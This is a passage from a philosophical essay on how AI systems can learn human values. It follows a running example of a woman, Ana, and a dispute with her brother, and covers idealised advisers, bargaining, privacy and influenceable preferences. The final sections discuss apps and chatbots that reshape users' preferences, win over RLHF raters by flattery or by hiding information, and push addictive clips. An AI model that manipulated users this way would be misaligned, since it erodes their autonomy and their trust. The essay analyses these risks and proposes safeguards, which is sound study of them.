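David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that a fully informed adviser is possible even for one person. To compare the lives Ana might lead, the adviser has to know what each would be like, and they think a person can fully appreciate some lives only from the inside. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Each makes full sense only to a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become both sorts would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference for either life.

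Sobel considers an adviser who experiences the lives one after another, forgets each one before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. crazy88 sets out Sobel's objections. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view is unlike living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. And an adviser who had known much better lives might see the actual Ana as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Even without amnesia, an informed Ana's outlook would change over time, so there would be a series of advisers, who might disagree.

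The post proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ana who had developed in different ways, and let some of them vote and trade. No member would need to live every life, but none could compare them all from experience. crazy88 argues that this limitation is acceptable because the parliament is only meant to help an AI find out roughly what Ana values, not to define it.

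A parliament needs rules, however, and they can decide the outcome. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in Bostrom's original version when it represents humanity, because it starts from what would happen if a randomly chosen member became dictator. Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad for the others as the heaven they would create is good. If negotiations fail, each of the others can expect

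0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for not creating hell, because everyone else would be slightly better off accepting a future worth nothing to them.

Norlin suggests limiting "full information" to what Ana herself is capable of knowing, so that her adviser needn't be a psychological chameleon. This seems right for anything an assistant is likely to do. An adviser with truly full information might not be much use to her anyway. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. It can explain the appeal only by warily comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. By definition, he would agree with the galaxy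 brain if he became it, but it is hard to say whether that would be insight or corruption.

Rosati's second objection is that Ana may not care about what her adviser cares about. As Norlin explains, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would like them to order chocolate pie gives them no reason to order it. Rosati also thinks the theory ties a person too closely to their current motivations and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of their motivations. On that view, an adviser who tells Ana to read is appealing to something she already cares about, while one who tells her to take up abstract jazz might not be.

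### How should someone be informed?

Brandt wanted facts to determine what is good for a person, without relying on anyone's values. J. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988) that choosing how to inform someone is itself a value judgement. If Ana scrolls for two hours a night, we could truthfully tell her that this takes up a twelfth of her day, or that it adds up to a month of every year. The second description may shock her into stopping even if the first doesn't. Always using the most vivid description wouldn't solve this, because a sufficiently vivid film of digestion could put anyone off dinner without showing that dinner is bad for them.

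An AI could give Ana every description, but she would have to take them in one at a time, and the earlier ones might affect how she understands the later ones.

Some information also changes the person who receives it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what certain experiences are like until they have had them, and that having them can change what people care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. Suppose Ana doesn't want children. An adviser who knew what motherhood would be like for her would have to know it as a mother does, and might want children for that reason. This wouldn't show that Ana is making a mistake now, because an equally well-informed version of her who had spent forty years without children might be just as glad of her life.

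Ana could ask how satisfied other parents are, and an AI could give her excellent statistics. Paul thinks this leaves out people's wish to make such decisions from their own point of view. She suggests they ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Ana's answer depends on her present attitude to change, and an AI would find it out by asking her.

### Two orders, two verdicts

Suppose Ana has to choose between taking a job abroad and staying near her brother. Before making up her mind, she decides to read her late father's letters about how she and her brother looked after each other, and a memoir by a woman who left her family at thirty and flourished.

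If she reads the letters first, they move her deeply, and the memoir then seems to be about someone who ended up alone. If she reads the memoir first, it thrills her, and the letters then seem to show a father teaching his daughter to put herself last. Both readings fit the texts, and neither involves a factual mistake.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose Ana starts by giving loyalty and independence a weight of 50% each. Whatever she reads shifts weight to the side it supports, by 0.6 times the weight she already gives that side. If she reads the letters first, they move her 30 points towards loyalty. Independence is then down to 20%, so the memoir moves her back by only 12 points.

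| Weight on loyalty | Letters first | Memoir first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one text | 80% | 20% |
| After both texts | 68% | 32% |
| Verdict | Stay | Take the job |

More reflection widens the gap. If Ana rereads both texts a few times, in any order, she ends up at 100% if she originally began with the letters and at 0% if she began with the memoir.

The result depends on the assumption that her existing values affect how much a text moves her. If each text moved her by a fixed 30 points, she would end at 50% in either order. So path dependence is partly an empirical matter, and it may be stronger for some values than for others.

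Carlsmith asks what could make one path the right one, and finds no good answer. More information won't help, since both Anas have read everything. Asking the actual Ana which order she trusts may not help, because she may have no view or a mistaken one. Her idealised self may not settle it either, since each of the two Anas would probably approve of the path that produced her, just as someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve of the brainwashing. Any further round of checking would itself need checking, which Carlsmith compares to a game of naming the largest number.

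Carlsmith allows that different paths of reflection might lead to the same values if people reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky's proposal can handle cases where they don't, because the AI should leave the options open when a person's paths have a lot of spread, meaning that they lead to different values. But someone has to decide which paths to include when measuring the spread.

### Options on a par

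Ruth Chang's work suggests that even someone who has reflected perfectly may sometimes have no answer to extrapolate. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things *on a par*.

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't automatically come out ahead. Similarly, a free plane ticket may not settle a decision about whether to emigrate. Chang argues that the two artists are still comparable. She imagines a painter called Talentlessi, who is so bad that Mozart is obviously more creative, and then a series of slightly better painters ending with Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could turn a painter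 who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

Arguments from small steps are risky, since a similar argument seems to show that nobody ever goes bald. John Broome thinks such cases are vague, meaning it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one option is better. This makes little difference to an AI trying to work out which life would be better for Ana, because on either view perfect information may not settle the question.

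In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that when someone's other reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Ana might commit herself wholeheartedly to being the sister who stayed. Tossing a coin, by contrast, would give her no new reason to stay. Chang's view also differs from Sartre's view, which Taylor criticised, that choosing is what gives a claim its force. Ana's brother and the job both have claims on her before she commits herself, and her commitment can't make a clearly worse option the better one.

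When people make a promise, they do something similar to creating a reason by an act of will. The idea may seem strange, but many people who have chosen a career or a partner would recognise the description.

A very good AI might predict with 90% confidence that Ana will commit to staying. If Chang is right, it still shouldn't turn the job down for her, because until she makes the commitment she doesn't have the reason that would justify staying. It could use the prediction in more modest ways, such as finding out when the offer expires. Carlsmith, influenced partly by Chang, reaches the related conclusion that people can't settle everything by trying to match an ideal version of themselves, and have to make some choices that shape who they are. If Ana learned that her ideal self would leave, she could still choose to stay.

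### Where different ways of reflecting agree

Even if no single way of reflecting is the right one, many reasonable ways may lead to some of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Arbital makes a similar point about humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so an AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree about them.

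The same rule works for Ana. Whether she reads the letters or the memoir first, she would want to know if her brother had stopped ringing because he was ill rather than sulking. An assistant that knew he was ill could safely assume she would want to hear it before sending an angry letter. Her verdict about the job depends on which she reads first, so the assistant should help her think about it and leave the decision to her.

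Someone still has to decide which ways of reflecting count as reasonable. If even being hit on the head counted, there would be no agreement and the AI would never act, but if only the engineer's favourite way counted, the AI would always find agreement. Including a doubtful one is usually safer than leaving it out, because an extra disagreement only means that Ana decides for herself.

An assistant can't run these reflections, so it has to guess how they would turn out. The model that Yun and colleagues tested often misjudged even the values people hold now. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help their friends to hold back, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He says they should do only what the friend would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought a superintelligence would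 need different precautions, but the advice suits an assistant that knows Ana from a few months of conversation.

We can also use idealisation without predicting anyone's final values. AIs will keep meeting situations that human concepts were not made for, and Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants them to extend those concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. For instance, people haven't had long to consider whether Ana is keeping in touch with her brother if a chatbot writes her messages. An AI that reasons about this in a way she would recognise as sensible can give her its reasons, and she can disagree. Carlsmith denies that AIs' values on reflection need to be exactly right, as they might if one of them were going to rule the universe.

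When reasonable ways of reflecting lead a person to different conclusions, leaving the choice to that person does nothing to protect anyone else. Huck might have come to see that Jim had as much right to freedom as he did, especially after more weeks on the raft. He might also have gone home, talked to the adults he respected, and become surer that he should turn Jim in. If both count as reasonable ways for Huck to reflect, the rule leaves the decision to him, and Jim's freedom depends on which way he goes. An assistant would need some other reason to refuse to help Huck send Jim back, and it would have to come from what Jim is owed.

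## How can AI learn the values that belong to a relationship?

Even if Huckleberry Finn told an assistant all about Jim, the assistant would have only Huck's word for what Jim was like and what he wanted. Likewise, everything Ana's assistant knows about her brother comes from Ana, who is angry with him, and he isn't there to correct her account or rate the reply.

Many people consult chatbots about someone who is absent. For *ASIDE* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues surveyed 90 young adults in relationships. Of those who had turned to AI after a quarrel, 56% had used it to work out what their partner was thinking or doing. One woman they interviewed said that when both partners do this, the result is "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a young American described getting ChatGPT's agreement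 before confronting someone, then telling that person they could ask the chatbot.

Suppose Ana's quarrel is about their mother, who now needs company at weekends. Ana writes that she drove their mother to every appointment last year, that her brother expects her to take the weekends too, and that she wants to tell him no. An assistant could learn how to answer in at least four ways:

| What it learns | From whom | What it tells Ana |
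|---|---|---|
| Which replies she approves of | Ana, and raters like her | She has done her share and should say no |
| Both siblings' preferences, added together | Ana and her brother, or guesses about him | To choose whichever arrangement has the highest total |
| The norms of a good assistant | People who judge how assistants should behave | That it has heard one side. It asks what her brother already does, then helps her write a firm but civil reply |
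| Terms that both siblings could accept | Both of them, or a simulation of both | To suggest alternate weekends and ask whether that would suit him |

### Approval and addition

Ana would probably rate the first reply highest. In the experiments on sycophancy, replies like it made people less willing to repair a relationship.

A defender of approval can answer that Ana cares about her brother, so his interests are already among her preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most alignment methods treat preferences as *asocial*, or independent of other people's. Engineers could instead model Ana with a utility function that depends partly on her brother's. His interests would then count only as much as she cares about him, which may be very little on the night she writes.

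Adding up both siblings' preferences gives him a place of his own. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and a decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the decision-maker's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which of the people they would be should give each the same chance.

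Suppose these are the siblings' gains and losses compared with leaving the quarrel unresolved:

| Arrangement | Ana | Her brother | Sum | Sum if his units count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He takes every weekend | 8 | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| They alternate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| She takes every weekend | −2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

With the original units, he should take every weekend, but if one of his units is worth two of hers, she should take them all. Their choices can't show which conversion is right, because the noisy-choice formula doesn't fix the size of either person's units.

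Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to share the same beliefs, which siblings in a quarrel seldom do. Ana and her brother, for example, may disagree about how often each of them visited last year. Adding his numbers to Ana's also counts his welfare twice if hers already include her concern for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern only a person's own good, from preferences that take everything into account.

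### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow *role norms*, the standards of conduct attached to its social role. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend to know the better option when a choice is hard. It also respects other people's preferences and values. For instance, if a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, the assistant might try to talk them out of it.

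They argue that developers already train chatbots on role norms without calling it that. A contractor who compares two replies for helpfulness and truthfulness is judging them by a standard, and may personally prefer the worse one. Developers could use the same method for Ana's message by asking raters which reply is better conduct for an adviser who has heard only one side. The raters don't need to know anything about her actual brother to answer.

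But the raters can share a blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of them are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority view will be harmful. They suggest choosing raters from the people a harm affects most. For advice about quarrels, that would mean including people who have received a message like the one Ana wants to send.

Role norms also don't settle her main question of who should take the weekends, because an assistant can be modest, honest and fair to an absent brother and still be unable to answer it.

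### Terms both could accept

*Contractualism* is a family of theories that base moral principles on what people would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe an agreement as one that leaves each party better off than their best alternative, without deception, manipulation or coercion. They suggest measuring mutual benefit by multiplying the parties' gains, a method that comes from the mathematician John Nash:

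mutual benefit = Ana's gain × her brother's gain

Only arrangements in which both gain are eligible, so alternate weekends win with a product of 9. Doubling his units would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged, so this method avoids the problem that made the sum unreliable.

Working out what people would agree to takes time and information, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use cheaper approximations when these are good enough. The most expensive method is to have the parties negotiate. A system can instead simulate the negotiation, which they call *virtual bargaining*, or apply a rule that worked in similar cases. It should pick the method with the highest expected value of

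mutual benefit − cost of the method

Suppose applying the rule "share weekends equally" takes no effort. The rule is worth 9 if Ana's brother is free at weekends and 0 if he works then, because he would turn it down. Ringing him lets the siblings find an arrangement worth 9 if he is free and 6 if he isn't, but we subtract 2, mostly for the awkwardness of the call. If there is a 50% chance that he is free, ringing is better, by 5.5 to 4.5. If the chance is 80%, the rule is better, by 7.2 to 6.4.

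The result again depends on the choice of units, so someone has to decide how much an awkward phone call matters compared with a fair division of weekends. If his units count double, the benefits double but the awkwardness of the call counts the same as before, and at 80% ringing comes out ahead by 14.8 to 14.4.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. When the models first chose which of the two methods to use, their accuracy and use of computation fell in between.

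The researchers defined the right answers as the ones a negotiation would produce, so the experiment shows that models can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure is morally correct. The cases also specified who would gain and lose, whereas Ana doesn't say what her brother would gain or lose. A simulation of him based on her message would include only what she chose to mention.

Zhang and colleagues cite a series of 25 experiments in which people judged someone else's views more accurately after asking that person, but not after trying to imagine the person's perspective. Their system, ASIDE, replays an argument a couple had by text message as a cartoon scene, with thought bubbles in which an AI model guesses what each partner was feeling. Each partner privately corrects the guesses about themselves, then edits the guesses about the other. They see each other's versions only when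 both have finished.

Ten couples tried it, and they changed or rejected 35% of the model's guesses about their own feelings, even though the model had both sides of the conversation. One woman had taken her partner's suggestion that they "cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, and discovered that he meant a short pause.

Participants felt more confident afterwards that they understood their partners, but the researchers didn't measure whether they did. The study also had no comparison group, so an hour of quiet reflection might have had the same effect.

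These results favour asking Ana's brother whenever he is willing to answer. If he isn't, the assistant can still use virtual bargaining to produce a proposal for Ana to put to him. The role norms of a good assistant would then require it to present the proposal as a guess.

### The same meaning, different weights

An assistant could guess better if it knew how people like Ana and her brother usually differ. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn this from groups. It separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. The shared meaning, called a *grounding*, ranks the options by how well they serve each value. A person's *value system* combines the values using weights that add up to 1, which represent how much that person cares about each one.

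Suppose Ana and her brother agree on how well three arrangements serve two values, family company for their mother and free time for themselves. Ana weights company at 0.3 and free time at 0.7, while her brother weights them at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Arrangement | Company | Free time | Ana's score | Her brother's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family every weekend | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Paid carer every weekend | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
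| Carer on Saturday, family on Sunday | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The siblings have opposite views of the first two arrangements, but Ana likes the third best, and her brother likes it almost as much as his own favourite. A record showing only that she chose a carer and he chose family would not have suggested this third arrangement.

The method learns the two parts from two kinds of comparison: which option serves a given value better, and which option a person prefers overall. It also groups people with similar weights, aiming for groups that represent their members well but differ clearly from one another.

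Engineers have to learn the meanings and weights together, not the meanings first and the weights afterwards. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, one option scores 1 and 0 on two values, another scores 0 and 1, and someone likes the first best, the second next and a third least. If the third option scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain this ranking. If it scores 0.3 and 0.7, each value still ranks the options in the same order as before, but no weights explain the person's ranking, because the third option always ends up between the other two.

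The researchers tested the method on 388 Swiss rail passengers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. It identified about 262 people who cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 who cared mostly about time, and 38 who cared mostly about cost. Business travellers were over twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The three groups' weights accounted for 84.5% of people's choices, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. An ordinary reward model that ignored the values reached 96%, so using values to describe people made the predictions noticeably worse.

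The test also didn't show that the passengers shared an idea of comfort. The researchers had defined it themselves, as fewer changes and more frequent trains, and generated the comparisons from that definition. They acknowledge that shared meanings may not exist in multicultural societies. Families may be a harder case, since people disagree far more about what makes a good son than about what makes a journey comfortable.

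### One person, several profiles

A passenger might care about time on a business trip and cost on a shopping trip. How much people care about each value may also depend on whom they are dealing with. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this in *Value Faces*, using 79 chats that 18 people, mostly students, had with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model rated how strongly each person expressed ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, in each conversation. The system then built a separate profile for each relationship.

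To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers set some conversations aside and used only the value ratings to guess which relationship each came from. They were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. Before seeing any results, participants also answered questions such as whether they showed more benevolence towards one person than another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71% of the time. These questions covered the largest differences the system had found, so it would probably do worse on smaller ones.

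Some of the differences may come from subject matter. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where people talked about little else. Others reflected a person's role. One student expressed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member.

Koo and colleagues assume that no profile is more authentic than the others, which their study could not test. The assumption is sensible for an assistant, because a man who teases his best friend and is polite to his boss isn't being false to either. One participant thought that he and a close friend would get on better if they were "less benevolent", because formality between them was a sign of distance.

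If Ana's assistant knows her mainly from her work emails, it may draft a letter to her brother that is considerate but formal, and he would find it cold. Her messages to him would better show how the two of them talk, but not whether she endorses how she behaves with him. She may give way in every argument out of habit and wish she didn't.

### A brother who hasn't agreed

Those messages are also partly his. Koo and colleagues removed names before the analysis and deleted the text afterwards, but the model still had to process what the other people had written.

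*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives an example of the problem. Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis. The assessment recommends that EU lawmakers consider protecting people in her position.

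*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle information that belongs to several people. It gave eight open models 97 scenarios about things like group photos and shared calendars. Six of the models recognised that the information belonged to several people in more than 90% of cases. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people it exposed, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing it was appropriate.

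The correct answer was always yes to the ownership question and always no to the sharing question. A model that treated every disclosure as suspect would have scored perfectly on both, so the scores don't show whether a model can tell a harmless disclosure from a harmful one. The models tested are also several generations old.

That distinction matters for Ana. People have always talked to friends about their families without asking permission, so an assistant can reasonably use what she tells it to answer her. Storing a profile of her brother's temper, health and finances is different, since he can't see it, correct it or ask for its deletion. Virtual bargaining creates some pressure to build one, because a more detailed model of him should give a more accurate result. Levine and colleagues also allow a rougher version that fills gaps with reasonable assumptions about people in general.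 This version would sometimes be wrong about him but would intrude much less.

If he uses the same assistant, it may already have his side of the story. It could then work out a very good compromise, but only by using what he told it in confidence. It should use that information only if both siblings agree, as the couples in the ASIDE study did.

### When the tie is abusive

Bringing both people together can be dangerous if one of them is afraid of the other. Zhang and colleagues excluded severe and unsafe conflicts from their study. They recommend that any such system check each person's willingness separately, let either person pause or withhold what they wrote, and stop the joint viewing if there are signs of coercion.

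Bargaining can also reward threats. Suppose Ana's brother says he will stop her from seeing their mother unless she gives in. This makes her best alternative to an agreement 10 units worse, so her gain from any arrangement rises by 10 units. Alternating weekends now gives a product of 13 × 3 = 39, while Ana taking every weekend gives 8 × 7 = 56, so the formula selects the arrangement he wanted. Levine and colleagues rule out coerced agreements, but an assistant can apply that condition only if it finds out about the threat.

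AI may also misjudge who is in danger if it relies on documents, which people who have been abused often don't have. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) reports how several models responded to a dispute between a professor and a student that included signs of violence. Claude and Qwen concentrated on protective advice, such as domestic-violence counselling, while Llama encouraged the user to see the other person's point of view. When Claude or Qwen gave protective advice to only one of the two people, it was usually the one with a medical report of bruises, even though the other had a fracture and no report.

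Ana's assistant can be careful without deciding who is the abuser. If she mentions threats, it can tell her where to get help and stop encouraging her to make up with him. If she is the one making threats, she may present herself as the victim, and the assistant may believe her. It can still refuse to help her pressure him into contact he doesn't want, because that is right whichever of them is telling the truth.

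### What do kin owe one another?

Even siblings who trust each other may have different ideas of family. Suppose Ana's brother belongs to a community in which keeping a parent company means staying overnight. He would give the arrangement with a carer on Saturday and family on Sunday only 0.3 for company, which would lower his overall score for it from 0.70 to 0.38. An assistant that assumed both siblings meant the same thing by "company" would recommend a compromise he dislikes, and might mistake his refusal for stubbornness.

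Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences are poorly suited to such disagreements because they leave out what a practice means to the people who follow it. Bowing, for example, is how some communities show respect, and staying overnight may be how this family does. If a system records only which group prefers overnight stays and which prefers paid care, the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues would have each side give its reasons and look for a value that covers both. They suggest that respect can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't. Ana and her brother might similarly agree that their mother should never feel like a burden, and then discuss which arrangement would achieve that.

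Some communities would object to the bargaining itself. On the Confucian view Ames and Rosemont describe, caring for a parent is part of being a son or daughter, rather than something siblings agree to because the terms are good. A contractualist can accept this and still help the siblings divide the work, as long as neither treats refusing to care for their mother as an option.

When people can't agree on common norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that each group can often use its own AI system, as long as this does little harm to outsiders. That would suit two families with different customs, but it won't help Ana and her brother, who have the same mother and need a single plan for Saturday. Their mother, whom nobody has asked yet, may also have an opinion about who keeps her company.

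## What if the AI changes the values it is learning?

Suppose that over a year of conversations, Ana's assistant keeps suggesting that grown children owe their parents very little. By the end she agrees. She leaves her brother to spend the weekends with their mother, feels no guilt, and says sincerely that she likes the person she has become. Asking someone whether they stand by a change is usually a good check on what an AI has learned about them. If a researcher asked Ana, she would say yes.

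Her approval tells us little about the assistant, because the assistant helped to produce it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might have this sort of effect. An automated tool flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed Claude a moral judgement or a decision that depended on the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher for topics like relationships.

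Among conversations that users rated, the flagged ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But they were still judging by their old standards, and someone whose standards had also changed would have had no reason for regret. The ratings are only suggestive, since the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, and some people may be glad to let someone else decide.

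### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a *Markov decision process*: a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their model has five parts:

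M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* a person can be in, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability of the next situation and cognitive state, given the current situation, cognitive state and action. R_θ is the score a person in state θ would give each step. An action can change the person as well as the world, and the same step can get different scores depending on the person's cognitive state.

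Suppose that on each of two evenings, Ana's video app can either stay quiet or push a run of clips it predicts will hook her. At present, Ana wants to be a reader, so she scores a quiet evening 2 and a push −1. A push turns her into a fan of the clips by the next evening. As a fan, she scores a push 6 and a quiet evening 0, and she would score the earlier evenings the same way. After a quiet evening, she is a reader, whether she was a reader or a fan before.

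| What the app does | Scored by Ana as she starts (θ₀) | Scored by Ana as she is each evening (θₜ) | Scored by Ana as she ends up (θ_H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays quiet twice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pushes twice | −2 | 5 | 12 |
| Stays quiet, then pushes | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pushes, then stays quiet | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the app goes by Ana's present scores, it should leave her alone. If each evening counts as she scores it at the time, the app should push twice, because pushing loses 3 points on the first evening and gains 4 on the second. If only her final opinion counts, the case for pushing is much stronger.

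Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions, where a person can change from the first to the second but not back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises the sum of scores, each given by the person's reward function at the time, will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

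These sums assume that present and later Ana score things in the same units, which is as doubtful as it was for Ana and her brother. If the fan's scores were half as large, pushing twice would earn only 2 by the scores she gives at the time, and the app would leave her alone. Adding up current scores can even go against what every version of a person prefers. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who gives being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, they score everything 20 points higher, giving being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. They would rather be left alone in either state, but the system earns more by keeping them influenced.

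### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. For Ana's two evenings they work out like this:

| Whose scores count | What the app does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's initial self | Stays quiet | Whatever she wanted at the start becomes permanent |
| Her current self | Pushes | The app gains by making her easier to please |
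| Her final self | Pushes | Her objections beforehand count for nothing |
| Her current self, with no planning ahead | Stays quiet | Tricks that work at once still pay |
| The self she would have been without the app | Stays quiet | The app can't help her do better than that |
| Her current self, with no influence on her wants | Stays quiet | The app can't teach her anything that changes her wants |
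| One self that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| Every self she could become | Stays quiet | Often no action is acceptable |

Two of the objectives that encourage an AI to change people's values are close to current practice. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning typically adds up engagement as it happens, so it serves the user's current self. In standard RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues compare to asking the final self. A chatbot can then score well by winning the rater over, for example by flattering them or hiding information.

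If Ana's initial self were the judge, the app would gain nothing by making her easier to please. But if she had already been a fan when she started using it, the app would have kept pushing, and it would have pushed her back whenever she drifted towards books. This objective can even lead a system to change someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that served his initial self would coax him into poetry and keep him there.

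A system that doesn't plan ahead can't change someone through a long campaign, but it can still use clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the user's lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a system picks each video to lengthen the whole session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it may come to behave as if it had planned the session from the start.

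Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to act only where every self agrees. A plan π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score from the viewpoint of θ. Among the plans that qualify, the system chooses one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This doesn't forbid all change. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare. In three of the paper's five main examples the rule recommends doing nothing, and it would also stop an app from coaxing a contented scroller into reading if present Ana objected.

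### Constraints on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and other long-term commitments, and abstract values. Ana's desire for another clip is a short-term want, while being a reader is part of her identity.

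The AI tries to improve its best estimate of Ana's well-being over a whole history τ of their interaction. Five "meta-preferences" limit how it may do so:

- *Inner coherence.* Her layers shouldn't conflict too much.
- *Reflective endorsement.* She shouldn't be too dissatisfied with the history when she looks back on it.
- *Bounded influence.* The AI shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast.
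- *Epistemic integrity.* It shouldn't make her factual errors worse.
- *Empowerment.* When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The formula for reflective endorsement is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here θ_T is her preference state at the end, and ε is how much dissatisfaction developers will tolerate. D_refl is high if, in that final state, she would prefer some readily available change to the history.

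Kanwal and Tran leave open how to calculate D_refl. One simple way is to take the highest score final Ana would give any plan and subtract the score she gives the plan the app followed. An app that stays quiet twice gets 4 − 4 = 0. An app that pushes twice gets 12 − 12 = 0, so leaving her alone and thoroughly manipulating her get the same result. An app that stays quiet on the first evening and pushes on the second gets the worst result, 12 − 6 = 6, because it has turned Ana into a fan who wishes it had started sooner.

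Aiming for inner coherence can make this problem worse. Present Ana scrolls and wishes she were reading, so her layers conflict. An AI could end the conflict by helping her read, but it could also talk her out of wanting to be a reader, which may be much easier. Kanwal and Tran have the first approach in mind, since in their example someone revises a practical goal to fit a deeper commitment. But the measures of conflict they suggest are symmetric, so the result is the same whichever layer changes.

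They acknowledge that the endorsement formula depends on when someone asks. They mention requiring endorsement over a period, or adding up regret with a discount for time, but say they chose a single final moment for simplicity. A longer period would help only if it began before the app had changed her.

They also don't expect endorsement to prevent manipulation alone. Bounded influence compares Ana's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and limits both the total difference and the difference at any one time:

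Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Suppose the change from reader to fan counts as a distance of 1. If the baseline is a quiet app and the app instead pushes twice, Ana is at a distance of 1 from the baseline after each evening, for a total of 2. This exceeds a budget B of 1, so the constraint rules out pushing twice, however happy she is afterwards.

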